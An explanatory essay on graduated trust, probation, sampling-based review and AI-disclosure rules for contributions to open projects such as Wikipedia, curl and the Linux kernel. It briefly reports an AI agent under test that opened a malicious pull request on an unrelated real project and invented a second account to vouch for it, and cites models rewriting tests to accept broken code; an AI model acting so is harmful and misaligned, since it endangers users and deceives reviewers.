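# Graduated trust and probation for AI-assisted contributions to open collaborative projects

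## How open projects took in work from strangers, and what AI changed

Open collaborative projects accept work from strangers. Wikipedia is the best known. Others include open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read, copy and try to improve), the question-and-answer sites of the Stack Exchange network, the preprint servers where scientists post new papers and, more formally, scholarly journals. Most practise some form of graduated trust, in which a contributor's record determines how much they may do and how closely others check their work. Newcomers and members under sanction may first have to complete a probation, during which their rights are restricted or all their work is checked.

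Open projects developed these arrangements around human volunteers. Since late 2022, language models have made it easy to produce an encyclopedia entry, a code change or a paper that looks competent, but checking one still takes somebody's time. The projects have responded with new rules, and they now also have to decide how to handle AI programs that contribute on their own.

### Five contributions and who checks them

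A contribution is anything an outsider offers to a shared project, whether an edit, an article, a code change, a bug report, an answer or a paper.

A reader who spots a wrong date in a Wikipedia article can correct it, and on most pages the new version goes live as soon as they save it. Volunteers check edits afterwards by watching a feed of recent changes and keeping lists of articles they care about, and almost anyone can restore the previous version in a couple of clicks. A mistake misleads readers until someone fixes it, which might take minutes for a famous subject and years for an obscure one.

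Software projects mostly review outsiders' work before accepting it. An outsider usually cannot change a project's code directly, so they copy it, edit the copy and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the project. A maintainer, someone with the right to accept or refuse contributions, then reviews the proposal and decides whether to merge it. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026), maintainers consider whether the change fits the project's conventions and design as well as whether the code runs, and the contributor's reputation and earlier dealings with the community affect the outcome. The caution makes sense because merged code goes out to everyone who installs the next release, and a security hole can remain there until somebody exploits it.

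An answer on a Stack Exchange site, like a Wikipedia edit, appears immediately. Readers vote it up or down, the person who asked can mark it as accepted, and moderators and members with a high enough reputation can edit or delete it. A bad answer harms the asker first, and then the people who find the page through a search engine and paste its faulty code into their own programs.

A physicist who wants colleagues to see a result quickly uploads it to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. Hundreds of volunteer specialists briefly look over submissions before they appear. According to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*, they check that a paper is in the right subject area and would interest professional researchers. If it seems acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up, typically within a day according to Scientific American. Nobody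 checks the proof or the data first. An error wastes readers' time, and the author can correct the paper but not easily remove it, because announced papers stay in the permanent record.

When the same paper is sent to a journal, an editor may reject it on sight or pass it to referees, usually two or three, who read it closely without pay. Authors often wait half a year or more. Errors that survive this process are especially harmful because other researchers, doctors and officials trust published work, and a retraction is slow and does not reach everyone who relied on the paper.

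### Effort as a filter

Much of the sorting at these institutions happened before review, because producing a plausible contribution took effort and some knowledge of the subject. Ashley Wolf, who directs open-source programmes at GitHub, the largest host of software projects, described this in February 2026 in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. (The title refers to 1993, when new internet users began joining the Usenet discussion groups all year round, instead of each September with the new students.) In the days of mailing lists, Wolf wrote, a new contributor had to subscribe, read along for a while, learn how to format a patch and explain why it mattered. This didn't guarantee good code, but most contributions came from people who had engaged with the project.

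The effort of preparing a contribution used to discourage strangers who had little chance of acceptance. Suppose acceptance is worth *b* to a stranger (a bounty, a line on a CV, a fix for a bug that annoys them) and the effort of preparing the contribution is *c*, measured on the same scale. Submitting is worthwhile only if their chance of acceptance is greater than *c*/*b*. People with a slim chance mostly stay away when *c* is a weekend's work, but if a model reduces it to a minute of typing instructions, the threshold drops close to zero and nearly everyone may as well try. The stranger's calculation leaves out the reviewer's time, a burden on someone else that economists call an externality. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) compares reviewers' time to a common pasture, where each herder gains by adding one more animal and everyone shares the damage.

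Because patches took effort to write, maintainers could also learn something from a quick look at one. Someone who wrote a fluent, correctly formatted patch had probably read the surrounding code.

With that filter in place, many projects could trust contributors by default, and a few gave them a great deal of freedom. Jazzband, a group of Python programmers who maintained projects together, let every member change the shared code directly. When its founder, Jannis Leidel, announced its closure in March 2026, he wrote that the group had suited a world in which the worst likely event was someone merging the wrong pull request by accident (quoted in Willison, 2026).

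The old way of working had problems too. Wolf concedes that the old barriers also kept people out, and the pull request, which GitHub popularised, was a deliberate and successful attempt to lower them. Noise also predates AI. Two large software projects, Mozilla and GNOME, built formal systems for sorting bug reports because most reports needed filtering before a developer spent time on them, and automated scanning tools were flooding maintainers with doubtful reports long before language models could write one. Raskin and colleagues note that AI help also lets in new contributors, some of whom the old barriers would presumably have stopped for no good reason.

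### Cheaper to create, as slow to review

Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, was the first to face the problem. Within days of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people had posted thousands of its answers. The site banned them, at first temporarily, because they were often wrong, typically looked plausible, and were very easy to produce, according to the AI Incident Database. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content* reported that a knowledgeable person had to read each answer in detail to find the wrong ones, and that the volume "swamped" the volunteers who normally did this. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) still used nearly the same wording in July 2026, widened to cover other generative AI. Models have become far more accurate since 2022, so the objection about error rates is weaker now, but answers still take less effort to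 produce than to check.

Wolf wrote, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." The claim comes without measurements from a company that sells AI coding tools, but it matches what maintainers report. At Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules on cloud systems, a maintainer noticed one day that 20 pull requests had arrived in 15 minutes. According to the project's account, published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a person still had to read and understand each one, judge its correctness and security, consider who would maintain the code in later years and, usually, go back to the author with questions. Thoughtful contributors further down the queue also wait longer. There are often few people to share the work. Researchers at Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 pull requests that coding agents had produced in mid-2025, and Help Net Security's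 *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reported that the reviewer was usually one developer working alone.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) takes its title from denial-of-service attacks, which knock out a server by flooding it with requests. According to a summary by Raskin and colleagues, the paper analyzed 294 software projects and found that pull requests rose in 2025 while the share merged fell, and that one-time contributors lost ground relative to everyone else. Worse submissions would produce that pattern, but so would tired maintainers who had become quicker to refuse strangers, and merge rates alone cannot separate the two explanations.

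AI already does some of the reviewing. Baltes and colleagues discuss how automated reviewers raise false alarms and miss real faults, so a person has to verify their comments, which sometimes takes longer than reading the code unaided. As long as a human must check or approve some part of each contribution, total human time rises with the number of contributions.

### Assisted, generated, slop, agent

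AI-assisted work is work that a person shaped and checked, while AI-generated work is model output that someone submitted largely unchanged. The same model may have written every line of both, so a reviewer who has only the finished text often cannot tell them apart. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, described a symptom of this problem in *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). Some contributors answer questions by pasting in long AI-written explanations, and Stenberg suspects that some of them do so because they do not understand the change they submitted.

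Maintainers and editors use "AI slop" to mean low-value AI-generated work that nobody really checked before submitting it. Drawing on earlier research, Baltes and colleagues describe it as work that looks competent but has little substance, takes far less effort than it would have without AI, and is easy to mass-produce. Stenberg refuses to use the word for AI-written security reports that are accurate but much too long, arguing that slop ought to mean wrong or misleading work. Baltes and colleagues reply that the padding is itself slop, since it adds to the reviewer's work without helping anyone assess the finding. Any count of slop therefore depends on the judgement of whoever classifies the work.

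An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as opening a pull request, without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is accountable for it. Many agents work on their operator's own projects. Willison writes that most changes to his projects now arrive as pull requests that the coding agents Claude Code or Codex opened on his instructions. He is both operator and maintainer, so no stranger is involved.

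### What the GitHub figures count

Willison's habit affects how to read the most quoted numbers on the subject, which come from GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). In March 2026 agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests on the site. By September the share was over 40%, or about 110 million pull requests that month, roughly six times the March number, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub dated the upturn to around June and credited better models, better tools and more computing in the cloud, without singling out one cause.

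The 110 million figure counts pull requests whose first draft came from an agent GitHub could detect. Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub treats the count as a minimum, because some agents leave no trace. The count doesn't measure what share of code agents wrote or whether anyone wanted the work. The report's activity totals generally include private projects, where a company's employees set agents to work on the company's own code. The same report includes GitHub's figure of 220 million pull requests now merged each month. If 110 million is more than 40% of the September total, that total was below 275 million, so, assuming the two counts are comparable, about four in five pull requests are merged. This suggests that the totals are not mostly unwanted work from strangers.

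The agent share seems to be lower when only public projects are counted. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), an outside tracker still in preview, put it at 21% of sampled pull requests at the end of October. The tracker relies on marks that agents leave in public, so its method may explain part of the gap.

Raskin and colleagues tried to count the unwanted contributions directly. They searched 10,000 of the most popular and mature projects on GitHub for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or a label, then removed false hits by hand. That left 1,786 pull requests up to the end of July 2026, in only 76 projects, two of which accounted for about 42% of the total. The monthly number rose from 62 in January to 335 in July. This must be a severe undercount, since the search misses any bad pull request that a maintainer closed without calling it slop, and the rise could partly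 reflect growing use of the label. These problems probably don't undermine another finding, that the flagged pull requests came from 1,074 different people and the typical author had just one.

### Too many, faulty, malicious

Complaints about AI contributions tend to conflate three problems that need different remedies: there are too many contributions, some are faulty, and a few are malicious.

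AI-generated security reports strained the curl project in two different ways within a year. In January 2026 it stopped paying people for reporting security holes because plausible but baseless AI-generated reports were taking up too much of its reviewers' time. Leidel put the share of reports that turned out to be real at under 5%. By October, better models had largely eliminated the invented reports, but the project was still swamped. The reports still coming in, about ten a day, were typically accurate, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop*. Sorting them took him most of a week, at the end of which curl had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities. People advised him to ignore the slop, but he answered that the holes were real and that ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed.

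The volume of submissions also causes other problems. Baltes and colleagues report that different people ran the same AI tools and sent the same bugs to the Linux kernel's security list, until Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Each report might be correct, but repeated copies add nothing. The Decoder reported that arXiv came under pressure from review articles and position papers, many of them AI-generated, which can wear out the volunteers who screen them even when they contain no false statements.

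Each faulty contribution does harm on its own. Baltes and colleagues collect examples from developers' discussions: a test rewritten to accept broken behaviour, a timing bug hidden behind a delay, and a model that invented outside services and then built stand-ins for them, so that its code fitted together but depended on services that did not exist. These anecdotes come from threads where people were already complaining about slop, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Faulty contributions and heavy review loads make each other worse, since a reviewer with too much to read misses more.

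A malicious contribution is designed to do harm once a project accepts it. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of AI models with live internet access when one agent targeted a real open-source project unrelated to the test. By Willison's account, the agent created a GitHub account, opened a pull request containing malicious code, and then created a second account, posing as another person, to vouch for the first. The attempt failed. The code was just as dangerous even though the agent's operator had not wanted any of this.

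A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. GitHub now lets projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open, which reduces the backlog. Requiring tests and evidence with each submission catches faults but gives reviewers more to read. A rule requiring contributors to declare AI use depends on their honesty, and the Institute's agent was willing to invent a colleague. The agent also needed only one pull request, so a limit on numbers would not have stopped it.

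## What graduated trust is and when it should catch errors

A graduated trust system has four parts: a set of levels, the actions each level permits, how closely others check work from each level, and the rules that move a contributor up or down. Some projects have such a system without writing it down. *You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of software projects' AI policies, found four projects, including curl and the Linux kernel, whose maintainers expect different things of different contributors even though the official policy doesn't distinguish between them.

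Discourse, forum software that many online communities use, has all four parts built in. Atwood (2018), in *Understanding Discourse Trust Levels*, describes five levels. A new member starts at level 0 and by default cannot send private messages, flag other people's posts, start more than three topics or write more than ten replies. Level 1 requires ten minutes of reading across at least five topics and thirty posts. Level 2 requires visits on fifteen different days, replies in three topics, and at least one "like" given and one received. To reach level 3, a member must have visited on half of the last 100 days and received 20 likes in that period, and moderators must have confirmed no more than five spam or abuse complaints against them. Staff appoint level 4 members by hand. Scrutiny also depends on level. When a level 3 member flags a level 0 member's post as spam, the software hides it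 immediately.

Demotion is rarer than promotion. According to Discourse's documentation, members keep levels 1 and 2 unless staff intervene. They lose level 3 if their recent activity drops below roughly 90% of the promotion requirements, though not in their first two weeks at that level.

These rules measure attendance, reading and popularity, but not whether a member's posts were correct. Wikipedia's automatic promotions are similar. Its user access levels page lists the first threshold as ten edits and an account more than four days old, and the next as 500 edits and 30 days. An account can reach either with edits of any quality, unless someone blocks it first. Such a record is decent evidence of commitment but only indirect evidence of competence.

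### Probation and its neighbours

Contributors leave probation by building up a record, which is how it differs from the other restrictions that projects impose.

A rate limit caps how much someone may submit in a given period, and it resets when the period ends, whether their work was good or bad. The Discourse caps of three topics and ten replies work both as a rate limit and as part of a probation, because they limit quantity but disappear once the member reaches level 1.

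A ban takes away the right to contribute, so a banned person cannot end it by doing good work. Discourse in effect bans suspended members from level 3 temporarily and puts them on probation everywhere else. After the suspension they can post again, but they are ineligible for level 3 until they have gone six months without another penalty.

A quality check examines a contribution regardless of who sent it. For example, many software projects run the same automated tests on every pull request, including those from their own maintainers. Wikipedia's pending changes setting is harder to classify. Under Wikipedia's protection policy, edits to certain pages by unregistered users and very new accounts stay hidden from most readers until an experienced editor approves them. The editor examines the edit itself, but only because of who made it, so the setting is probably best understood as probation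 that applies to particular pages.

### Free identities and the cost to newcomers

Probation puts newcomers under suspicion before they have done anything wrong. A project could instead trust everyone until they misbehave, much as Jazzband did, but then a bad record has to follow the person who earned it. On most sites it doesn't, because anyone can open a new account in a minute. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses the consequences. In one of its examples, a girl who said she was 15 spent months deceiving an online support group for parents of premature babies. Afterwards, members agreed to give a coordinator information to verify that they were parents, and the atmosphere of suspicion put off some newcomers.

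Friedman and Resnick's model is a repeated game. In each round, the players pair off at random and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. After every round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive. Everyone can see what each identifier has done in the past, but a new identifier is free, and a cheater who takes one looks exactly like a genuine newcomer. Players also occasionally cheat by mistake. They measure success by the average payoff per player per round, so full cooperation scores 1.

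If players cannot change identifiers, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Everyone cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and cheats for one round against anyone who broke it. Players then always cooperate except when they make a mistake or punish someone for one.

This rule fails when players can get new identifiers at will, because a player can cheat, collect 2, and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. In principle, a harsher rule can deter this by having everyone stop cooperating forever after any act of cheating. But a single accidental act of cheating would then end cooperation for everyone, and in a large population someone makes that mistake in almost every round.

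A sturdier convention makes newcomers pay dues. Newcomers cooperate with veterans, and veterans cheat them with some probability *d*. Cheating another veteran gains a player 1 now. With probability 1 − α the player is still around in the next round, having to start again as a newcomer. If they then meet a veteran, being a newcomer costs them 2*d* on average. If they meet another newcomer it costs them *d*, because a veteran could have collected dues from that person. In a large population with few mistakes, a fraction α of opponents are newcomers, so cheating doesn't pay as long as

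(1 − α)(2 − α)*d* ≥ 1.

When a tenth of the players leave each round, *d* has to be about 0.58, so veterans must cheat newcomers in nearly six out of ten meetings. The average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), which is about 0.95 here and falls to 0.89 if a fifth of the players leave each round. Each player loses roughly half of one round's benefit over their whole stay, which matters little to someone who stays for years but a lot to someone who comes only once or twice.

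Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does substantially better, given a large population, rare mistakes and α below 0.3. Veterans must expect to do enough better than newcomers that they won't cheat and start over, and the most efficient way to create that gap is to transfer something from newcomers to veterans. Slow starts, in which newcomers play for low stakes until they have a reputation, are less efficient because nobody gains what the newcomer loses. Most probation in open projects looks like a slow start, since veterans gain nothing when an honest newcomer's good edit waits three days for approval.

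An entry fee could replace the dues, but it can keep out poor players. In one of their examples, losing a given sum matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. Cheating gains a player 1, so the fee would have to exceed 100 to deter the wealthy. A poor player who expects to stay ten rounds can gain only about 10 from joining, so they won't join.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary certifies one identifier per person in each community, using a cryptographic technique that prevents it from learning which identifier it has certified. This is like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter. Anyone may still take part under an ordinary free identifier, but other players will distrust them. The system makes full cooperation possible again without publishing anyone's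 real name. However, each person has to prove who they are to the intermediary, and someone could still get extra identifiers by borrowing other people's names.

Friedman and Resnick state that reputation in their model is a motive for good conduct and does not signal skill. This limits how far their result applies to open projects, where a good deal of faulty work comes from well-meaning people. When a newcomer is honest but might be incompetent, early scrutiny catches mistakes, a benefit their model does not include.

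### A probation with numbers

Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, dealt with the opposite case in 1943, in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*. A production line has no motives, only an error rate. If each contribution counts as an item coming off the line, his plan is about the simplest formal probation there is:

1. Check every contribution until *i* in a row have passed.
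2. After that, check only a fraction *f*, chosen at random.
3. If a checked contribution fails, go back to checking everything.

Suppose each contribution is faulty with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and reviewers notice every fault in the work they check. The derivation, which Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out, starts from how long each phase lasts. Write *q* = 1 − *p* for the chance that a contribution is sound. The expected wait for *i* passes in a row is

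*u* = (1 − *q*^*i*) / (*p* *q*^*i*).

During light checking, each new contribution has a chance *fp* of being both faulty and checked, so this phase lasts *v* = 1/(*fp*) contributions on average. Reviewers check all *u* contributions in the first phase and *fv* in the second. The share they check in the long run is therefore

*F* = (*u* + *fv*) / (*u* + *v*) = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*i*).

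The catch rate is the share of faulty contributions that a system stops or later removes. The escape rate is the share of all contributions that are faulty and undetected. If reviewers miss nothing, the catch rate under Dodge's plan is *F* and the escape rate is *p*(1 − *F*). The table uses *i* = 20 and *f* = 0.1, which means that after twenty passes in a row, reviewers check one contribution in ten. The last column allows for reviewers who miss faults.

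| Contributor's error rate | Average length of full checking (contributions) | Share checked (*F*) | Escape rate | Escape rate if reviewers notice half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 | 12% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 36 | 24% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 72 | 48% | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 429 | 91% | 1.9% | 15% |

The plan works well for contributors with very low or very high error rates. Reviewers spend little time on the contributor with a 1% error rate, who makes few errors anyway, and the one with a 20% error rate rarely leaves full checking. More errors escape from contributors in between. Someone with a 10% error rate eventually passes twenty checks in a row, and then makes about a hundred contributions before a check catches a fault. Ten of those hundred are faulty, and nine get through. The escape rate peaks at about 5.2%, for an error rate just under 10%, so a project that used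 this plan would know the worst case for any contributor whose error rate stays constant.

The benefit comes entirely from differences between contributors' error rates. Suppose two people contribute equal amounts of work, with error rates of 1% and 20%. Under the plan, reviewers check about 51% of the combined work, and about 1.4% of all the work is faulty and gets through. Checking the same share at random would let through about 5.1%. If both people had error rates of 10%, random checking would do exactly as well as the plan.

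All of these figures are long-run averages. Hryniewicz notes that the standard formulas assume an endless production run. Many contributors to open projects submit only once, while they are still in the full-checking phase, which gives good protection but saves reviewers no time. The plan can therefore reduce the work of reviewing regular contributors, but it does little for a maintainer who gets most pull requests from one-time contributors.

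If reviewers notice only half the errors in the work they check, the escape rate for a contributor with a 20% error rate rises from 1.9% to about 15%. A reviewer who overlooks an error lets the faulty contribution through and also records a pass, which helps the contributor escape full checking. The contributor now appears to have a 10% error rate, so reviewers check 48% of their work instead of 91%, and stop only half the errors in that. The 5.2% ceiling no longer holds either, because even checking everything would let half the errors through. Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* shows a comparable effect in a related plan at the US National Center for Health Statistics, which accepts or rejects medical records in batches. A batch with 14% of its codes wrong had about a 5% chance of acceptance if checkers caught every error, but a 71% chance if they missed half.

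Reviewers can also make the opposite error, a false rejection, in which they refuse or punish a sound contribution or an honest contributor. If reviewers wrongly fail 5% of the sound work they check, the careful contributor with a 1% error rate needs an average of about 41 contributions to get through full checking, up from 22. Reviewers then check 27% of that contributor's work instead of 12%.

Later designs make the plan more lenient or stricter in ways that resemble rules in open projects. In a version Dodge and Torrey proposed in 1951, full checking returns only if a second failure follows soon after the first. This is more lenient toward people who make occasional mistakes but slower to react when someone's work suddenly gets worse. A 1955 plan by Lieberman and Solomon has several levels, with less checking at each successive level. In Belyaev's 1975 version, a failure during full checking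 increases the number of passes needed to leave it, and a source with a high enough error rate never leaves.

### Five premises and their objections

Put together, the case for graduated trust rests on five premises.

1. Identity persists. A person with a bad record cannot easily swap it for a clean one.
2. The past predicts the future. Contributors whose earlier work was sound will mostly go on submitting sound work.
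3. Errors are independent across contributors. One person's mistakes do not tend to coincide with everyone else's.
4. Penalties are felt. Losing a level, or starting again, costs the contributor something they care about.
5. Reviewers can see the errors in the work they check.

If all five premises hold, a project can shift reviewers' time from people who rarely make mistakes to people who often do, and honest contributors will have a reason to stay careful. There is a serious objection to each premise.

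Free accounts make it hard to keep identity persistent. The AI Security Institute's agent opened a second account just to vouch for its first. Probation still helps, because a new account goes back to full checking. The burden falls mainly on honest newcomers, who look the same as returning offenders, and on their reviewers. Zig, a programming language project that bans all AI contributions, treats reviewing a first pull request as an investment in someone who may become a regular contributor. *You can contribute if you* reports Zig's argument that first pull requests made with AI use up this reviewing effort, while the reviewer learns less from them about whether the newcomer will become a regular contributor.

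Another response is to make records follow people between projects. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* suggests cross-project reputation and checks that an account belongs to a real person, but warns against turning open source into a closed system. Friedman and Resnick described the same trade-off in 2001. A bad record hurts a person more when it covers more places, but wider coverage makes it easier to connect activities the person has good reasons to keep apart, such as a job and a support group for alcoholics.

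Some direct evidence supports the premise that past work predicts future work. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of people paid to do small online tasks, found that the quality of their work was consistent over long periods. They also got faster with practice, by about 25% on one type of task. But those workers repeated similar tasks, while a programmer who has fixed twenty spelling mistakes might next offer to rewrite the login system.

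A short record is weak evidence. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) makes the general point that this kind of sampling is used to decide whether to accept work, not to estimate its error rate. Someone with a 10% error rate has a 12% chance of passing all of the first twenty checks. At the usual 95% confidence level, twenty straight passes rule out only error rates above about 14%.

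A trusted contributor's error rate can also change, sometimes deliberately. If it jumps to 20%, perhaps because they have started submitting model output unread, there is a 36% chance that one-in-ten checking will have found no errors after fifty contributions. A contributor who knows the rules can do more damage by submitting twenty sound contributions, waiting for light checking to begin, and then submitting only faulty ones until a check catches one. On average, nine get through before the tenth is caught, so nine of every thirty contributions are undetected faults, an escape rate of 30%. In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that the plan guarantees a maximum escape rate even when the error rate varies, and for these settings that maximum is 30%. A contributor can exploit the plan this way because they can read a project's promotion rules on its website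 and need to know only which phase they are in. Critics have called the case unrealistic because it requires an all-knowing "evil demon" on the production line, which was a fair objection for factories.

Reviewers may not rely much on records. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which reviewers rated ten signs that a newcomer's AI-authored pull request deserved attention. They gave the highest ratings to things the newcomer did during the current review, such as keeping the change small, supplying test evidence and responding properly to comments. Profile reputation and promises of future commitment mattered less. These ratings show what persuades reviewers, which may differ from what predicts good code. But if conduct during a single review does help predict good code, a project could judge newcomers fairly well before they have a record.

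The independence premise gets less attention than the others, and AI seems to threaten it most directly. Dodge's plan keeps a separate record for each source. If a hundred trusted contributors all use the same coding model and an update makes it worse, a failed check sends one of them back to full checking while the other ninety-nine carry on. Each lets through nine faulty contributions on average before a check catches one, or about 900 in total. If the project recognised the common cause at the first failure and put everyone who used that model back under full checking, it would let through only about nine. It would need to know which tools people used. Duplicate reports on the Linux kernel's security list show that people who share tools can produce the same work, and presumably they could make the same mistakes too.

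Penalties work on people who want to come back. A regular contributor who loses merge rights has lost something valuable, while a stranger who wanted one accepted pull request for a CV can walk away. AI also makes it easier to start again, since a record of twenty contributions that once took months of free time to rebuild might now take an afternoon. Reviewers still have to read all twenty, so a penalty can end up making more work for the project than for the contributor. Dodge did not need to assume that anyone wanted to come back, because closer inspection of a production line catches faults without deterring anyone. Graduated trust needs that assumption mainly for deterrence, so a project that gave up on deterring one-time visitors could still use probation to filter their work.

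A contributor's record consists of reviewers' verdicts, so everything else depends on whether reviewers can see the errors. If they miss faults at random, records make contributors look better than they are but still rank them in roughly the right order. The problem is worse if some people's faults are harder to spot than others', because the record then partly measures how convincing the work looks, and language models are good at producing convincing work. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* raises a related concern about software that would judge how seriously a contributor is engaging with a project: AI could fake the signals such software uses as easily as it produces the contributions. Human checkers also tend to agree with an answer they can see. Harris reports that medical coders who could see the original coder's answer agreed with wrong ones as much as 70% of the time in some studies,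 and pull request reviewers always see the proposed answer.

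## Rules on declaring AI use and answering for the result

Reviewers miss some faults in finished work, so many projects also make rules about how contributors produce it. The rules in force in late 2026 combine three requirements. A ban forbids contributors from using AI for a given kind of work. A disclosure rule lets them use it as long as they say so. Both are provenance rules, because they concern how a contribution is made. A responsibility rule makes contributors answer for what they submit, however they made it, and would make just as much sense if AI did not exist.

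### Two test patches

Suppose Alice asks a model to fix a bug and submits faultless code without telling anyone she used a model. Bob submits a patch with a note that a model wrote most of it, and the patch corrupts files on some machines.

| Rule | Alice (flawless, undeclared) | Bob (faulty, declared) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Disclosure rule | Breaks the rule | Complies |
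| Responsibility rule | Complies | Has to answer for the fault |

The disclosure rule is meant to stop reviewers from reading too quickly because a patch looks like the work of someone who understood it. Bob's note gives the reviewer a reason to slow down, and if they then find the bug, the rule has worked. Alice's silence did no harm this time, but it would matter if her model turned out to make the same subtle mistake everywhere, because the project could not tell which patches to re-examine.

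The responsibility rule addresses errors that nobody takes responsibility for. It leads to a sensible result for both patches, but only after someone has found Bob's bug. A ban treats the two patches alike, so it is hard to defend on grounds of quality unless AI work is so often bad that sorting it takes more effort than the good patches justify. A ban makes more sense where the use of AI is itself the problem.

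### Bans

Copyright is the clearest case of that. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied the AI rules of 67 open-source projects in *To Ban or not to Ban?* The maintainers of QEMU, a program that emulates one kind of computer on another, decline anything they believe includes or derives from AI output, because they see no settled legal basis for its copyright and licence status. The NetBSD operating system's developers presume model-written code is "tainted" and need the core team's written approval before adding any. Neither project would welcome Alice's patch more than Bob's, because testing the code can't settle who owns it.

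As the previous section described, Zig's ban protects the time that reviewers invest in future regulars. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports a much narrower ban, found in the revision history of projects' AI policies, that probably reflects a similar concern. This ban stops contributors from using AI on issues that maintainers have labelled as easy and supplied with instructions. Projects usually set such issues aside for beginners to learn on, and even a good fix from a model leaves beginners with one fewer.

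English Wikipedia tightened its rule in March 2026. As Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, the previous guideline only barred editors from generating new articles from scratch, while the new one also bars adding model-written content to existing articles. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of them after checking, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also still use machine translation from other language editions. More than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it. The ban was still in place in October, when IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) covered a volunteer's account of the AI-written content that was getting past it.

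Supporters gave different reasons for the guideline. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, worried about scale because an AI agent can run day and night and cause far more disruption than a human editor. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that humans write their content. Limiting the volume of AI contributions would weaken Lebleu's reason but not Barkeep49's, which applies even to a single flawless paragraph. The exception for polishing makes the rule easier to accept but harder to apply, because a reader who sees only the polished paragraph cannot tell whether the model supplied only the wording or also the facts.

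Many projects that accept AI-assisted work still ban AI for particular tasks. Hora and colleagues found that 27.8% of AI policies forbid it in comments, discussions and code reviews. Yang and colleagues found that 43% of projects that accept AI under special conditions exclude some uses of it, such as submitting fully generated pull requests or unverified security reports.

### The Linux kernel's tag

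The best-documented trial of a disclosure rule was at the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. At a summit in late 2025, kernel developer Sasha Levin pushed maintainers to write down what they agreed on. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised a written rule but did not commit to enforcing it, and the rule shipped with Linux 7.0. Under the original version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, contributors who had AI help were to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model version.

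By July 2026 developers were arguing over whether to keep the line. Koolstra's *Re: Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026) records that Jeff Layton wanted to drop it because many people did not use it and it gave AI companies free advertising. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that they should get people to follow the rule, and that he would accept a made-up model name as long as he could see that someone had used a model. He later explained that reviewers needed to evaluate such patches differently from purely human ones. Another developer used the information to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it, but needed only a sentence in plain English at submission, not a formal tag.

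The developers compromised on a shorter line, "Assisted-by: LLM". Christian Brauner's patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) made this change. According to the accompanying message, at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. It was also unclear who had to use the tag. One participant asked whether it applied to a patch that a model produced from a single prompt, to one that the contributor then carefully reviewed, and so on through lighter kinds of help. Another thought the rule couldn't be enforced, because contributors could leave out the tag and deny having used a model, and probably already had in the memory-management part of the kernel.

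In October Levin proposed removing the tag requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate carried the tag. Many contributors did not know about it, and others deliberately left it off. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Laurent Pinchart argued that clear expectations are useful even if some people ignore them, and Torvalds responded by attacking the idea of forbidding any tool. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, considered the removal certain. By early November the Linux kernel guidance no longer mentioned the tag.

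The 10% figure is the share of all changes that were tagged, not the share of AI-assisted changes that were. If AI helped with 20% of all changes, half of the AI-assisted ones were tagged. If it helped with 80%, only one in eight was. The developers believed that AI use was much wider than the tags showed, but nobody had measured it.

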